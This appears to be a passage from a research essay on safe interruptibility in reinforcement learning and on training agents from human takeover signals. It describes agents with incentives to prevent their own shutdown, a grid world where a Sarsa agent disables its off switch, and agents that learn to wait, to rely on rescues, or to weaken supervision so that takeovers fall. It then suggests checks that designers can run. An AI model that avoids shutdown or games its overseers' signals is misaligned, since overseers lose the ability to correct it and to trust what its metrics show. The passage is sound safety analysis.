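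*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains why an agent can have an incentive to prevent its own shutdown or to seek it. If being shut down brings a return of 0, the agent does better by preventing it when it expects a positive return from continuing, and by seeking it when it expects a negative one.

In Orseau and Armstrong's definition, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best with no further interruptions. They allow the chance of interruption to rise towards certainty, but only slowly enough that the agent keeps trying all its actions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies the same idea to groups of agents.

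A second example from Orseau and Armstrong shows why off-policy learning matters. An agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to another state for a reward of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. Suppose a supervisor interrupts the agent in the second state at least half the time and forces an action with a reward of 0. Moving is then worth less than 1.75, so an agent that counts interruptions when estimating values stays where it is.

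Sarsa's values include the supervisor's actions because each update uses the next action executed, even if the supervisor forced it. Q-learning's updates use the best next action instead, so its values leave out the supervisor's actions and it still learns that moving is better. Orseau and Armstrong modify Sarsa to leave them out too, by drawing the next action in the update from the agent's own policy. Langlois and Everitt prove a more general version of this result and conclude that the supervisor's influence on the values depends on which next action the update uses, not on whether the algorithm is off-policy. A multi-step return can therefore bring the supervisor's actions back into the values, even in an off-policy algorithm.

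HACO's cost value seems to pair an overridden action with the next state. This pairing also makes the values reflect the supervisor's rescues, so the agent could learn to rely on them.

Ignoring interruptions isn't always desirable. Langlois and Everitt also tested a grid world in which drinking whisky earns a small reward but makes the agent's later actions partly random. Q-learning drank the whisky because it computed its values as if it would stay in full control, while Sarsa with executed actions avoided it. In another grid world, where the agent could disable its off switch, Q-learning left the switch alone and Sarsa with executed actions disabled it.

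RLIF trains an agent to avoid takeovers, so it is not safely interruptible. Off-policy learning can make an agent indifferent to having its actions replaced, but RLIF also subtracts 1 from the reward for each takeover, and Q-learning maximises that reward like any other.

### When a takeover is evidence about quality

A defender of RLIF can reply that the method is meant to teach the agent to avoid takeovers. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already written a correct reward and that interruptions aren't part of the task. RLIF has no such reward. Its only evidence of how well the agent is doing comes from the supervisor's takeovers, so an agent indifferent to them would have nothing to learn from.

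This reply works as long as the agent can reduce takeovers only by doing better in the supervisor's judgement. It doesn't cover poor behaviour that the supervisor tolerates or can't see. It also fails if the agent can affect the supervisor's ability to notice a problem or take control. Fewer takeovers would then be evidence of weaker supervision rather than better driving.

A supervisor may take control for reasons unrelated to how well the car is driving, such as a closed road, a low battery or the end of the working day. A −1 for such a takeover teaches the car to avoid roads or times of day for no good reason. The supervisor could mark these takeovers so that the designer can remove the penalty but keep the transitions. Marking them matters more if the agent keeps learning after deployment, because people need to be able to stop it for reasons other than its performance.

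### Checks on a trained agent

The failures in the earlier experiments were easy to see. For example, cars in HACO's ablations stayed still or sought rescue, and the agent misbehaved constantly under the +1 reward that PVP abandoned. Milder versions of these failures could go unnoticed, but a designer can look for them.

Testing the agent without takeovers shows whether it relies on being rescued. Yin and colleagues disabled the pedal and counted timeouts, dropped objects and departures from the workspace as failures. Counting timeouts matters because a motionless robot would otherwise never fail. The operator could still stop the robot in an emergency but couldn't correct it and let it continue. In road tests, a safety driver should have the same role, and the designer should count each stop as a failure.

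During training, the designer should track task progress alongside the takeover rate. If takeovers fall while progress stays flat or falls, the agent may be learning to wait. Takeovers per kilometre are harder to misread than takeovers per hour, because a car can have zero takeovers per hour by staying parked, but then it covers no distance. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, people controlled the robot for 14.29% of steps with a method called AutoSERL and 54.03% with HIL-SERL, but AutoSERL succeeded less often (73.67% compared with 83.67%). This shows that fewer takeovers need not mean better performance, although AutoSERL reduces takeovers through automatic help, not because the agent learns to avoid them.

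Movement alone is a poor measure of progress, since a car can keep moving while only circling a car park. Lin and colleagues regularly let the policy run without automatic help and measure how far it advances along the path of a successful demonstration. They also limit how far it may stray from that path. These measurements affect only the length of the next unassisted period, so the policy gets no reward for doing well on them.

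The designer can test how much the result depends on the penalty's exact position by moving the penalty a few steps and retraining. In the original corridor, slow is still the best choice if the penalty moves from $s_2$ back to $s_1$ or $s_0$. With a late supervisor, even a one-step shift can change which action gets the blame. A large change in behaviour therefore suggests that the supervisor's delay matters. If the behaviour hardly changes even when the penalties are placed at random, it probably comes mostly from the demonstrations or corrections. The existing log is enough for a first test, but each version needs several training runs, and a new policy would prompt different takeovers from those in the log.

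Finally, the designer can plot the learned values of the executed action and the best alternative over the last 50 or so steps before each recorded takeover. With RLIF, both should fall as an unavoidable takeover approaches, and the gap between them should be widest at the mistake. If the values stay near 0 until the last step, the penalty hasn't spread back to earlier actions. If they rise towards the takeover, as they do for PVP in the corridor, the learner is giving credit for needing a rescue. The same plot for ordinary starting states can show whether standing still has a higher value than setting off.

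Deng and colleagues made similar plots of estimated task progress. In one attempt to insert a memory module, the estimate stayed low and flat until the automatic system stepped in at step 13, and then rose until the attempt succeeded at step 42. On held-out insertion attempts, the average estimate was 0.53 for successes and 0.09 for failures. Some of this difference arises because they trained the estimate to rise steadily during successful attempts and stay at 0 during failed ones. A designer with such an estimate can compare it with the values learned from takeovers. Where the two disagree, a recording of the drive may show whether the supervisor saw a danger that the progress estimate didn't reflect, or whether the agent has learned to avoid a takeover without getting closer to its goal.
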